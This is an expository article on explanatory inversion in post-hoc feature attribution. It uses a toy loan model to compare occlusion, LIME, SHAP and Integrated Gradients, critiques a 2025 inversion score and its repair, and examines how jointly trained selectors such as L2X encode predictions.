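# Explanatory Inversion in Post-Hoc Attribution: Explanations That Follow the Output Instead of the Decision Process

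## What attribution methods do and what explanatory inversion means

Explanatory inversion is a failure of some methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. An explanation should show how the inputs led to the prediction, but an inverted explanation starts from the prediction and picks out inputs that would justify it. Zhen Tan and colleagues introduced the term in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* in April 2025. They asked whether popular post-hoc attribution methods, such as LIME and SHAP, end up "rationalizing predictions from the output rather than reflecting the true decision process".

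An attribution is a set of scores, one for each input feature, for a single prediction. If a model $f$ takes $d$ features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a number $f(x)$, an attribution method returns a vector $\phi$ of $d$ numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this vector as distributing credit or blame for the prediction among the features. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. The attribution lists sneezing and headache as contributing to the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu.

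A post-hoc explanation is produced after the prediction and plays no part in it. Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2018), in *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*, describe post-hoc explanations as ones "never used to make the predictions in the first place". They contrast them with their own network, which generates a small linear model for each input and applies it to get the answer, so the prediction has to pass through the explanation. Because a post-hoc method has no such tie to the prediction, its scores may match what the model did but are not guaranteed to.

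A toy case small enough to check by hand shows the difference. A bank's model takes two features of each applicant as input, income and credit history. It outputs 1 (approve the loan) when income exceeds 50 and 0 (refuse it) otherwise. The model does not use credit history, but 95% of the bank's applicants either have a good credit history and are approved or have a bad one and are refused.

### Four methods

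To score a feature, a method must compare the prediction with what the model would return if the feature were absent. Most models cannot accept a missing value, so the user picks a baseline, a reference value that stands for absence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) includes a baseline in its definition of attribution because people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with the case where the cause is missing. The paper suggests a black image as the baseline for image models. For the loan model, the baseline $x'$ will be an income of 40 and a bad credit history.

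**Occlusion** replaces one feature with its baseline value and records how far the output falls:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_1, \dots, x'_i, \dots, x_d)$$

For an applicant who earns 60, replacing the income with 40 turns approval into refusal, so income scores $1 - 0 = 1$. Replacing the credit history changes nothing, so history scores 0. For a refused applicant, an income baseline of 40 is useless because the model refuses at 40 as well. With a baseline of 60, the refused applicant's income scores −1. Occlusion is known to miss features that can substitute for each other. If a model approves when either income or savings is high, and an applicant has both, removing either one alone doesn't change the approval, so both features score 0.

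**LIME**, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on many altered copies of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues first recode the input as a row of on-off switches, for instance one per word of a text or one per patch of an image. They then turn switches off at random, ask the model for its output on each altered copy, give more weight to copies close to the original, and fit a linear model $g$ that predicts those outputs from the switches:

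$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is its row of switches, $\pi_x(z)$ is its closeness to $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that keeps $g$ short enough to read. The linear model $g$ is a surrogate, a simpler model used to explain the original, and its coefficients are the attribution. If "off" means the baseline value, the output in the approved applicant's case equals the income switch, so the surrogate gives income a coefficient of 1 and history a coefficient of 0.

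**SHAP** averages the change that a feature makes to the output over every order in which the features could arrive. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the formula from game theory, where Shapley had used it to divide a joint payoff among players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

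$N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. Averaging over orders corrects the flaw in occlusion, so income and savings in the case above now score ½ each. Lundberg and Lee proved that these are the only additive scores that meet three conditions they thought desirable, including that the scores and a base value add up to the output.

The proof leaves open what $v(S)$ is, and the choice matters a good deal for the loan model. The baseline version of SHAP agrees with occlusion, giving income 1 and history 0. But Lundberg and Lee defined $v(S)$ as the expected output given only the features in $S$. Suppose half of all applicants earn more than 50. The expected output is 0.5 with no information, 0.95 given a good history, and 1 given an income of 60. For an approved applicant with a good history, the formula then gives income 0.275 and history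 0.225. History gets nearly half the credit even though the model ignores it, because it carries information about income. These values correctly describe how the features change the expected output, but they are a poor guide to what the model would do if somebody changed the credit history. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers are split over which version to prefer. Some hold that the expectation version confuses association with causation, while others object that the baseline version tests the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data. Below, SHAP means the baseline version unless the text says otherwise.

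**Integrated Gradients** moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up how steeply the output responds to each feature along the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Sundararajan and colleagues showed that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and that a variable the function does not depend on always scores zero. The first result assumes that the function has no jumps. The loan model jumps at 50 and is flat everywhere else, so its slope is zero wherever it is defined, and computing the formula numerically would give income a score of 0. If a steep smooth curve replaces the jump, such as the logistic function applied to income minus 50, income scores about 0.9999 and history scores exactly 0.

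So the four methods agree on the loan model, once each has a suitable baseline and the threshold is smooth enough. They often disagree elsewhere, but this does not necessarily mean that any of them is wrong. Take a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Sundararajan and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, whereas the Shapley formula splits it evenly, and they call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. Changing only the baseline can also change the scores. Sarpong and Commey apply Integrated Gradients to the product of two numbers at (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0) each number gets ½, and from (1, 0) the second gets everything. Methods also disagree widely on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues on six methods and four tasks, where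 the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction fell below 0.5. An odd score may therefore be a right answer to a question the reader did not have in mind, so it would be a mistake to blame inversion for every such score.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize much of the literature for conflating the two. A system trained to imitate human explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, but nothing in that training makes them faithful.

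Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If it is not, the explanation is harmful because it is persuasive. They also describe a hypothetical explainer that is useful but not faithful. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon trust the better-looking explanations and reject the others, so they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlighted text has nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human ratings of an explanation nor the performance of its users should count as evidence of faithfulness.

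It is harder to say what does count as faithful, because the field has no agreed account of what a model's "reasoning process" is. Jacovi and Goldberg collected the assumptions that researchers make in practice. One of these implies that an interpretation is unfaithful if it results in different decisions from those of the model it interprets. They report this as a working assumption and leave its merits for later discussion. They also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses information, and a patient enough critic will always find an input on which the two disagree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction and the graded view from the 2020 paper, and adds the requirement that a check on an explanation must be able to refute that explanation.

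### Dependence on the model and dependence on the output

All four methods use the model's outputs, so the objection that an attribution "depends on the output" is too vague. Occlusion runs the model once on the original input and once more for each feature. LIME runs it on altered copies of the input, 5,000 of them when Ribeiro and colleagues timed it on a random forest. Exact SHAP needs a value for each of the $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features, and Integrated Gradients typically evaluates the gradient 20 to 300 times. Every attribution has to depend on how the model's output varies with its inputs, because otherwise the scores could not be about the model.

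Suppose instead that an explainer receives only the input $x$ and the single output value $f(x)$, and never runs the model on any other input. Its scores have the form $\phi = h(x, f(x))$ for some fixed rule $h$. Any two models that give the same output for this applicant must then get identical explanations, however much their outputs differ for other applicants. A second bank that approved loans on credit history alone would also approve an applicant with an income of 60 and a good history, so this explainer would explain both approvals in the same way. Occlusion would explain them differently, since at the second bank it gives history a score of 1 and income a score of 0.

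As a working definition, explanatory inversion is the failure in which an explainer derives its explanation from the output and would give much the same explanation if the model had reached that output in another way. Both conditions are necessary. An explainer can use the output and still track how the model reached it, as occlusion does. An explanation can also stay the same when the model changes because the change did not affect the features that mattered. The definition uses "much the same" because inversion is a matter of degree. A method can run the model many times and still rely too heavily on the output. Tan and colleagues replace this definition with a formal one and a numerical score.

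An attribution method can run the model on many inputs and still produce a poor explanation, as an experiment by Al-Shedivat and colleagues suggests. They trained ordinary networks to recognise handwritten digits and to judge whether film reviews were favourable. The networks worked from clean inputs, but LIME had to explain their predictions using separate, simpler features, to which the experimenters added more and more noise. LIME's surrogates matched the networks' predictions almost perfectly however noisy the features were, and did so even when the experimenters removed a random part of the features. A surrogate can therefore match the output easily, and a close match is not evidence that the explanation rests on anything the network used. The experiment does not show inversion, because nobody changed how the networks arrived at their predictions to see whether the explanations would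 change too.

### An inverted explainer for the loan model

The simplest inverted explainer for the loan model gives credit history +1 for every approval and −1 for every refusal, and leaves income out. Its explanations depend only on the decision. They are still quite plausible, because loan officers do care about credit history and in 95% of cases the applicant's history points the same way as the score.

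People also explain their choices in ways that may not reflect how they made them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people gave sensible-sounding reasons for their choices when the experimenters had reason to think something else had caused them. Such reasons are rationalisations, which are justifications found after the fact that may or may not name the real cause. The parallel does not settle how much harm rationalisations do. *Position*, a defence of post-hoc explanation in scientific work, observes that human experts rationalise and still perform reliably.

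Anyone who trusts the inverted scores for the loan model will wrongly predict what would change its decision. For example, the model refuses an applicant who earns 30 and has a bad credit history, and the explanation gives her history a score of −1. She concludes that she should repair her credit history, spends two years doing so, and applies again on the same income. The model refuses her again. An approved applicant who earns 60 will worry about a missed payment, which would make no difference, but not about a pay cut to 45, which would lose him the loan. In both cases, using the explanation to predict the model's decision gives a different result from the model's own, which makes the explanation unfaithful under the working assumption reported by Jacovi and Goldberg.

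An explanation can be unhelpful without misleading in this way. For example, the exact occlusion score of 1 for income is not very helpful. The applicant cannot learn from it that the threshold is 50, and the score would have been 0 with a baseline of 55 instead of 40. But a reader who keeps the baseline in mind can infer nothing false from the score, because changing this applicant's income from 60 to 40 does reverse the decision, and changing the credit history does not.

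The error can also stay hidden for a long time. A bank employee who reads the inverted scores and guesses new decisions from credit history alone will be right 95% of the time, as long as the applicant pool stays the same and nobody acts on the advice. Comparing the scores with the decisions will not expose the error, because the explainer computed the scores from the decisions and the two agree in every case. A test that could expose it has to change the applicant's features or the model and check whether the scores still hold.

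## The 2025 experiments with planted features

The experiments in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* change the input features but not the model. Tan and colleagues trained models on synthetic data, then planted a feature in the test inputs that correlated with the output only at test time. The models had no reason to learn this correlation, because it was absent during training. If explanations get worse once the feature is planted, the researchers take this as a sign that the explanation methods pick out whatever correlates with the output. They conclude that LIME and SHAP are prone to inversion on tabular, image and text data, and more so when the data contain spurious correlations, which are associations that play no part in producing the output.

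It is not clear whether *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* has passed peer review. The preprint is marked "Under review". The paper has a page on the website of ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, but the page gives only the title and abstract and names no track or workshop. ML Anthology's index page for *Tan, Zhen* does not list the paper under 2025, which suggests that it is not in the main ICML proceedings, though the index may be incomplete. For now, it is safer to treat the work as a preprint.

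### Reliance, faithfulness and the inversion score

The paper's Definition 4.1 contrasts how much an attribution depends on the output with how much it depends on the input. Inversion is greatest when the attributions follow the output and do not respond to the input at all. This is close to the informal idea of an explainer that uses only the decision, such as the one that gave credit history +1 for every approved loan.

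The contrast is hard to apply to a real method, however. A trained model computes its output from its input, so an experimenter cannot vary the output while keeping the input fixed. If an explainer receives the output separately, the experimenter can give it a false output and see how the scores change. Occlusion and SHAP instead get their outputs by running the model, so changing the output for a given input would require changing the model.

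To get a number, the authors measure two quantities and combine them, and they call the whole framework Inversion Quantification. Reliance, $R$, is meant to capture how far the attributions depend on the output. Faithfulness, $F$, is meant to capture how well the attributions match the effects that the features have on the output. The inversion score is

$$IS = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 + (1-F)^2}{2}}$$

An explanation with no reliance and perfect faithfulness scores 0. One with full reliance and no faithfulness scores 1, if both quantities stay between 0 and 1.

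For a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) explained with SHAP, the paper reports a reliance of 8.7% and a faithfulness of 67.3%. The shortfall in faithfulness is 32.7%, so

$$IS = \sqrt{\frac{0.087^2 + 0.327^2}{2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0076 + 0.1069}{2}} \approx 0.239$$

which agrees with the reported 24.0% up to rounding.

Almost all of that 24% comes from the faithfulness term. The score would still have been 23.1% if reliance had been zero, so a method that made the same errors about the features' effects but had no tendency to work backwards from the output would have looked nearly as inverted as SHAP.

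The formula also gives the same score to explanations with different faults. An explanation with full reliance and perfect faithfulness, which is accurate and changes with the output, scores $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71. So does one with zero reliance and zero faithfulness, which is wrong about every feature and unrelated to the output, as random scores would be. A reader needs the separate values of $R$ and $F$ to distinguish these cases, so it matters whether $R$ measures what it should.

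### The score for a sum of two numbers

Using the paper's definitions, both quantities can be calculated by hand for $f = x_1 + x_2$ with a baseline of (0, 0), though the paper does not do this itself. The right attribution is undisputed here because each feature contributes its own value. Exact SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients all give the scores $(x_1, x_2)$.

These scores change by the same amount as the output. If $x_1$ rises by 0.3, its score and $f$ both rise by 0.3. Under the main text's definition of reliance, $R$ is then 1, which means the explanation depends fully on the output. But the paper reports a reliance of 0 for its linear task.

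A different definition of $R$ in the appendix may explain this. The proofs there define $R$ as 1 minus the correlation between the attributions and the output. For the sum of two numbers the correlation is perfect, so $R = 0$, consistent with the reported value. But this definition reverses the meaning of reliance. An explanation now gets a high $R$ for failing to follow the output, and the inverted explainer for the loan model gets an $R$ of 0 because its scores follow the decision perfectly.

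A reported zero would also make sense for a method that returns slopes, such as a linear surrogate fitted to the raw feature values. The slopes of $x_1 + x_2$ are (1, 1) at every input, so they don't change with the output. SHAP does not return slopes, so its zero on a linear task still makes sense only under the appendix's version of $R$.

The second quantity, faithfulness ($F$), should be 1 for exact attributions, but it has no upper or lower limit and grows with the attributions. Every attribution in the table below is exact. The last two columns give the inversion score for the main text's $R$ and for the appendix's $R$.

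| Input and exact attribution | $F$ | $IS$ with $R = 1$ | $IS$ with $R = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | 1.58 | 1.41 |

Under the main text's $R$, none of these correct explanations scores below 0.71. Under the appendix's $R$, only one gets a perfect score, although they differ only in the size and sign of the inputs. Changing the unit of measurement from thousands to hundreds would also change the scores. The reported percentages may come from a rescaling that keeps $F$ between 0 and 1, since a near-zero score on the linear task requires an $F$ close to 1. But the formula alone does not keep $F$ in that range.

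The theory is also inconsistent about how inversion depends on the attributions' sensitivity to the input. Under Definition 4.1, inversion is greatest when that sensitivity is zero, but in the proof of Theorem 4.5, the inversion score rises as sensitivity increases. An explanation that hardly changes with the input is therefore close to the worst case under the definition, as far as the input is concerned, while in the proof its low sensitivity keeps its score down.

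An explanation can also be correct without changing with the input. The slopes (1, 1) are the same for every input, and they describe the function correctly everywhere.

The preprint gives no link to code, so readers cannot check which version of $R$ produced the tables or how $F$ was scaled. The experimental numbers still have some value, but a high inversion score is not by itself evidence that an explanation came from the output.

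### Results with and without the planted feature

The experiments use synthetic data so that the experimenters know which features determine the right answer. In each of three domains, they computed the inversion score on test inputs without a planted feature, planted one, and computed the score again. In tabular data a feature is a column, and in images it can be a single pixel, which the experimenters tie to the output at test time. The results have 15 rows across the three domains, and each row pairs a type of model with an explanation method.

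| Model and method | $IS$ before planting | $IS$ after planting | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with SHAP | 24.0% | 38.2% | 14.2 |
| Convolutional network with SHAP | 46.4% | 62.8% | 16.4 |

A convolutional network, often used for images, is a neural network that passes small filters over its input. The inversion score stayed near zero on the linear task.

The large rises suggest that something about the explanations changes when the planted feature is added. But the scores are already high without it. The convolutional network scores 46.4% with no planted feature, which is higher than the random forest scores with one. Most of what the score picks up in the network's explanations therefore comes from something other than the planted correlation.

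### What a score on a planted feature can mean

The experiment assumes that a model trained without the correlation does not use the planted feature, so any explanation that gives the feature a non-zero score must have based that score on the output. But a model can respond to a feature that was not useful in training, and a non-zero score is then correct.

Occlusion is the clearest example of this, because its score for a feature is nonzero only if replacing the feature changed the output. If a planted pixel gets an occlusion score of 0.05, darkening that pixel lowers the model's output by 0.05, regardless of what the experimenters intended the model to learn.

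Such responses are easy to produce by accident. Suppose that a corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. In a plain neural network, the weights attached to that pixel start at random values, and training does little to correct them because multiplying them by 0 always gives 0. If one of these leftover weights adds 0.05 to the output when the pixel is white, the model will respond to the first image with a white corner. In a convolutional network, the filters that pass over the corner were trained on the rest of the image, so a bright dot in the corner can trigger them as it would elsewhere. In a random forest, if a column of pure noise was present during training, some trees will have split on it by chance.

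If the experimenter makes the corner white in every image that the model assigns to class 1 and leaves it black in the others, occlusion with a black baseline gives the pixel 0.05 in the first group and 0 in the second. The pixel's score then matches the predicted class exactly across the test set. Occlusion computes each score from a single image and the model's leftover weight on the pixel. It does not use the planted correlation to justify the prediction, although the pattern of scores could suggest that it does.

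Most of these methods cannot detect the correlation directly. Occlusion, LIME and the baseline version of SHAP explain one input at a time, using the model, that input and some way of representing an absent feature, but not the other test inputs. Apart from sampling error, a correlation that exists only across the test set can affect the scores only through the model's responses, or through a baseline or sample of typical feature values that the experimenter takes from the test data.

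The loan model is a clear comparison because it really does ignore everything except income. Suppose the bank adds the colour of the application form as a feature, and the model still approves incomes above 50. During one week, every applicant with an income above 50 happens to use a blue form, and everyone else uses a white one. Changing the colour of a form never changes a decision, so occlusion, baseline SHAP and LIME all give colour a score of 0, even though colour predicts that week's decisions perfectly.

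The version of SHAP that Lundberg and Lee defined, which uses expected outputs, behaves differently. Leave credit history aside and compute the expectations from that week's applicants, half of whom earn more than 50. The expected output is 0.5 with no information and 1 given either an income of 60 or a blue form. The two orders in which the features can arrive then give

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \phi_{\text{colour}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.25$$

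Colour receives as much attribution as income because it carries information about income, as credit history did in the earlier calculation. The equal attributions describe the week's data correctly but are misleading about the model.

Hugh Chen and colleagues named this choice in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They argued that neither version of SHAP is better in general and that the choice should depend on the purpose. Their first example is credit risk, where an applicant wants to know what would change the model's decision. Their second is biological discovery, where a researcher uses the model only to find variables that carry information about an outcome. A score on a planted feature that the model ignores is an error for the applicant, but the biologist might want to know about it, at least if the correlation were real and not planted.

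A planted feature can therefore receive a non-zero score for at least three reasons: the model responds to the feature, the method describes the data rather than the model, or the method worked backwards from the output. Only the last is inversion, and the rise in the inversion score alone does not distinguish it from the others.

The design would partly answer this objection if the faithfulness score $F$ reliably rewarded exact attributions. Faithfulness is supposed to compare the attributions with the features' real effects on the output. If the planted pixel changes the output by 0.05 and the explanation assigns it 0.05, a sound measure would count that in the explanation's favour, and the inversion score would not rise on that account. The rise from 24.0% to 38.2% would then reflect a genuine mismatch. But when the model is the sum of two numbers, $F$ gives exact attributions scores anywhere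 from −1 to 2. Planting a feature also changes the inputs, and often the outputs, so it could change $F$ and $R$ even for explanations that remain exactly right.

Two further checks would make the experiment more informative. The simpler one is to change only the planted feature and see whether the output changes. If it does not, but a method meant to describe the model still gives the feature a clear score, the explanation is wrong about that feature. The other is to train a second model on data in which the correlation is present, so that it relies on the feature, and compare the explanations for inputs on which both models return the same output. An explainer that tracks the models should give the feature a much higher score for the second model, while one that starts from the output would score it similarly for both.

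### Whether the score adds to existing tests

Researchers already had several ways to test attributions, and an appendix to the paper compares the new method with three of them. An infidelity test perturbs the input, uses the attributions to predict how much the output should change, and measures the error. Stability tests check whether similar inputs get similar explanations. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring features first and measures how quickly the output falls.

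The argument for a new score is that the three older tests measure how accurate or stable attribution scores are, but not whether they depend on the output. The inversion score includes a term for that dependence. An explainer could in principle do well on all three older tests and still derive its explanations from the output instead of the decision process.

Two of the older tests detect the inverted explainer that attributes the loan model's decisions entirely to credit history. In an infidelity test, changing the history does not have the predicted effect, and in a deletion test, removing it does not change the approval. The explainer would pass a stability test, because two similar applicants usually get the same decision and therefore the same explanation.

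The harder case is an inverted explainer that happens to be right. This explainer uses only the decision. It gives income a score of 1 for every approval and 0 for every refusal, and always gives credit history a score of 0. Occlusion with a baseline income of 40 produces the same scores as this explainer for every possible applicant.

The two explainers give different results at the second bank, which approves loans on credit history alone. Occlusion attributes the decisions to credit history, while the inverted explainer still attributes them to income. That explainer therefore meets the working definition of inverted even at the first bank, where all its scores are correct.

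No infidelity, stability or deletion test at the first bank can distinguish these two explainers, and neither can the inversion score. $R$ and $F$ are functions of the model's behaviour and the attributions, which are identical in the two cases. Planting a feature in the test inputs would not help either, since the first bank's model ignores it and both explainers give it 0. This limit applies to any score computed from one fixed model, however it is defined. To detect inversion in such a case, an experimenter has to change the model while keeping the output the same.

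For the same reason, reliance is a poor sign of inversion even where it is consistently defined. An accurate explanation will usually change when the output changes. Occlusion's income score at the first bank equals the decision, so it follows the output as closely as any score could. Baseline SHAP scores must add up to the output minus a fixed base value, so their total rises and falls with the output.

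### Reproduce-by-Poking

The paper also proposes a repair, Reproduce-by-Poking, which works on top of an existing attribution method. The user starts with the scores that LIME, SHAP or another method has produced. The procedure then perturbs the input, runs the model forward again and measures a deviation, $\delta$. It divides the original attribution $a$ by an amount that grows with that deviation:

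$$a' = \frac{a}{1 + \lambda\delta}$$

The user chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much a deviation lowers the score. With an attribution of 0.4, a deviation of 0.2 and a $\lambda$ of 0.1, the new score is $0.4 / 1.02 \approx 0.392$.

Running the model forward is a sensible way to look for inversion because it adds evidence that the original output does not contain. But if $\lambda$ and $\delta$ are nonnegative, the correction can only move a score towards zero. It cannot reverse a wrong sign or increase a magnitude that was too small, so a feature that wrongly scored 0 stays at 0.

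These limits all matter for the inverted loan explainer that leaves income out. Suppose it gives credit history a score of 1, and the deviation is also 1, the whole range of the model's output. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the score falls to about 0.91. Income, the only feature that affects the decision, still scores 0, so an applicant who reads the repaired explanation will still try to improve her credit history. A larger $\lambda$ would lower the credit history score further, but no value of $\lambda$ would raise the income score above 0.

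When $\lambda\delta$ is small, the correction can reorder only features whose scores were already nearly equal. A feature with a score of 0.400 that falls to 0.392 drops below one that stays at 0.395, but not below one at 0.390.

According to the abstract, the repair is guaranteed to reduce inversion under the paper's framework. Theorem 5.1 is meant to supply this guarantee, and its proof shows that the correlation between attributions and output falls. That is an improvement if high reliance means a high correlation, as the main text suggests. But the appendix defines $R$ as 1 minus the correlation, so the same fall raises both $R$ and the inversion score. The guarantee therefore depends on a definition of reliance that does not fit the zero reported for the linear task.

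Shrinking the scores can also change $F$ for reasons unrelated to accuracy. For the sum of two numbers, reducing both attributions by 2% lowers $F$ from 2 to 1.96, which counts as better because it is closer to 1. The same reduction lowers an $F$ of 0.5 to 0.49, which counts as worse. If the experiments used $F$ as written, a method that shrinks scores should therefore improve $F$ in some settings and worsen it in others.

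The measured effect of the repair was small and mixed. The abstract reports an average reduction in inversion of 1.8%, which refers to a drop of 1.8 percentage points in the extra inversion caused by planting. That extra inversion was 14.2 points for the random forest with SHAP and 16.4 for the convolutional network. The figure does not mean that the inversion score itself fell by 1.8 points, because the extra inversion is the difference between the scores with and without the planted feature. This difference would also shrink if the repair left the score with the planted feature unchanged and made the score without it worse.

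The average of 1.8 points weights the three domains equally, though they contribute different numbers of rows. Averaging over all 15 rows gives about 1.56 points. The extra inversion increased after the repair in 4 of those rows.

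## Explainers that pass on the prediction through the choice of features

It is easier to tell whether an explainer worked backwards from the prediction when the explainer is a selector, a network trained to read the whole input and choose a few features as the explanation. Jianbo Chen and colleagues introduced such a method, L2X ("learning to explain"), in 2018, and Jinsung Yoon and colleagues followed with INVASE. Both train the selector together with a predictor, a second network that has to give the answer from the selected features alone.

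Once trained, a selector explains a new input in one pass, whereas LIME and SHAP need many runs of the model. But Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the selector can make the prediction itself and pass it on through its choice of features, which they call encoding. The selected features may therefore not faithfully explain the prediction, even though the predictor receives no others.

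### Why joint training rewards a code

For each input $x$, the selector produces a mask $s$, a row of ones and zeros with a 1 for every selected feature. The masked input $m(x, s)$ keeps the values of the selected features and replaces the others with a mask token, a value that no real feature takes. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim q_{\text{sel}}(s \mid x)}\bigl[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda R(s)\bigr]$$

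The first term is high when the predictor gives the correct label $y$ a high probability. The penalty $R(s)$ grows with the number of selected features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. INVASE uses this form, while L2X has no penalty and fixes the number of features in advance.

This objective doesn't require the predictor to use the values of the selected features. The predictor also receives information about which features are unmasked, and during training it adapts to how the selector chooses them. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has ten classes and images of 784 pixels. Suppose the selector recognises the digit from the whole image, then selects only the fourth pixel of the top row for a three, the fifth for a four, and so on. The predictor learns that an unmasked fourth pixel means "three", whatever the pixel's value. It can then match the selector's accuracy with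 one unmasked pixel per image. Showing the strokes that make up a three would take many more pixels, so this code scores better on the objective.

Jethani and colleagues prove a general version of this as a lemma. Suppose that the input fully determines the label, that there are no more classes than features, and that the penalty rises with every added feature. The best solutions then select at most one feature per input. The proof counts masks. The number of masks that select at most $n$ of $D$ features is

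$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{D}{i}$$

For 784 pixels and $n = 1$ this gives 785 masks, including the empty one, and only ten are needed to encode ten digits. Selecting more pixels cannot improve the prediction and increases the penalty. Label noise does not remove the problem, because each mask can then stand for a set of class probabilities, and selecting up to two pixels already allows 307,721 masks.

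The lemma describes the best solution, which training might never reach, but L2X came close on MNIST. Jethani and colleagues tried limits from 1 to 200 pixels and kept the smallest one that brought accuracy within 5% of the 97.8% scored by a network that saw the whole image. L2X scored 96.0% with a single pixel, far more than the value of one pixel could support.

A pure code of this kind fits the working definition of inversion. The selected pixel depends only on the predicted digit, so it would be the same if the selector had recognised the digit in some other way. The pixel also determines the predictor's answer, since the predictor receives nothing else. A check of the predictor alone would therefore find nothing wrong, even though the decision happens in the selector, which the explanation leaves out.

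### A feature that decides which branch applies

Joint training can also hide a feature that matters for every input. Jethani and colleagues show this on synthetic data with eleven independent features. In one dataset, the label depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$ when $x_{11}$ is negative, and on $x_3$ to $x_6$ otherwise. A complete explanation should always include $x_{11}$, because it determines which other features affect the label.

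But the selector can show $x_1$ and $x_2$ on one branch and $x_3$ to $x_6$ on the other. The selected set then identifies the branch, so adding $x_{11}$ would increase the penalty without improving the prediction. The paper proves in another lemma that the preferred solution leaves out features whose only role is to choose a branch, provided that each branch uses a different set of features. Medical data may contain such features. In patients with chest pain, a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury, can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. An explanation that shows only the scan leaves out the troponin result that made the scan relevant.

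Across three such datasets, L2X selected $x_{11}$ for 24.3% to 61.5% of inputs and INVASE for 37.6% to 47.2%. The lemma predicts 0%, and Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete training in INVASE and to feature limits in L2X that were high enough to include $x_{11}$.

*Hide&amp;Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) offers another explanation for rates near one half. In practice, both methods replace hidden features with zero, so the selector can show $x_{11}$ when it is positive and hide it when it is negative, and the predictor then treats a zero as "negative". This hides the feature half the time without reducing accuracy. In the paper's own runs on the same three datasets, INVASE identified $x_{11}$ about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%.

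An explanation that leaves out $x_{11}$ is incomplete, but it is not inverted, because the mask still shows which branch the input took, and the branch is part of how the label came about. Two inputs with the same label get different explanations if they took different branches, whereas an explainer that used only the label would give both the same explanation.

### Retraining on masked inputs and training on random masks

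One test of a selection is to hide all the other features and see whether a model can still predict the label. But a model trained on complete images may behave unpredictably on an image with one visible pixel, so ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains a new model on masked inputs.

Jethani and colleagues object that the new model can learn the code. If every image of a 3 in its training data has only the fourth pixel unmasked, it will learn that this pixel means 3, just as the original predictor did. It will then classify the digits well, and the explanation will score well on the test.

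Their alternative, EVAL-X, trains the evaluating model on random masks. A coin flip determines whether each feature is kept, regardless of the image, so the pattern of the mask carries no information about the label. At best, the evaluator learns how well the visible values predict the label. On L2X's single pixels, its accuracy is 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

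The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because EVAL-X was trained on images in which coin flips kept about 392 of the 784 pixels, and practically never on an image with only one. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with 2,048 separately trained models, one for each subset of the eleven synthetic features, and found similar performance, but nobody could repeat that check for every subset of 784 pixels. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because no evaluator could get close to 96% from the value of one pixel.

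### The REAL-X comparison

REAL-X, the fix proposed in the same paper, also trains its predictor on random masks. Only the selector adapts to the other network, so encoding the prediction in the choice of features brings no benefit, because the predictor can't learn the code. Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation method as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor jointly. The MNIST results were as follows.

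| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

BASE-X shares its optimisation method with REAL-X, so its large fall suggests that joint training is the cause. BASE-X encoded some ones and sevens by selecting few or no pixels. The fall for INVASE is harder to interpret because INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation.

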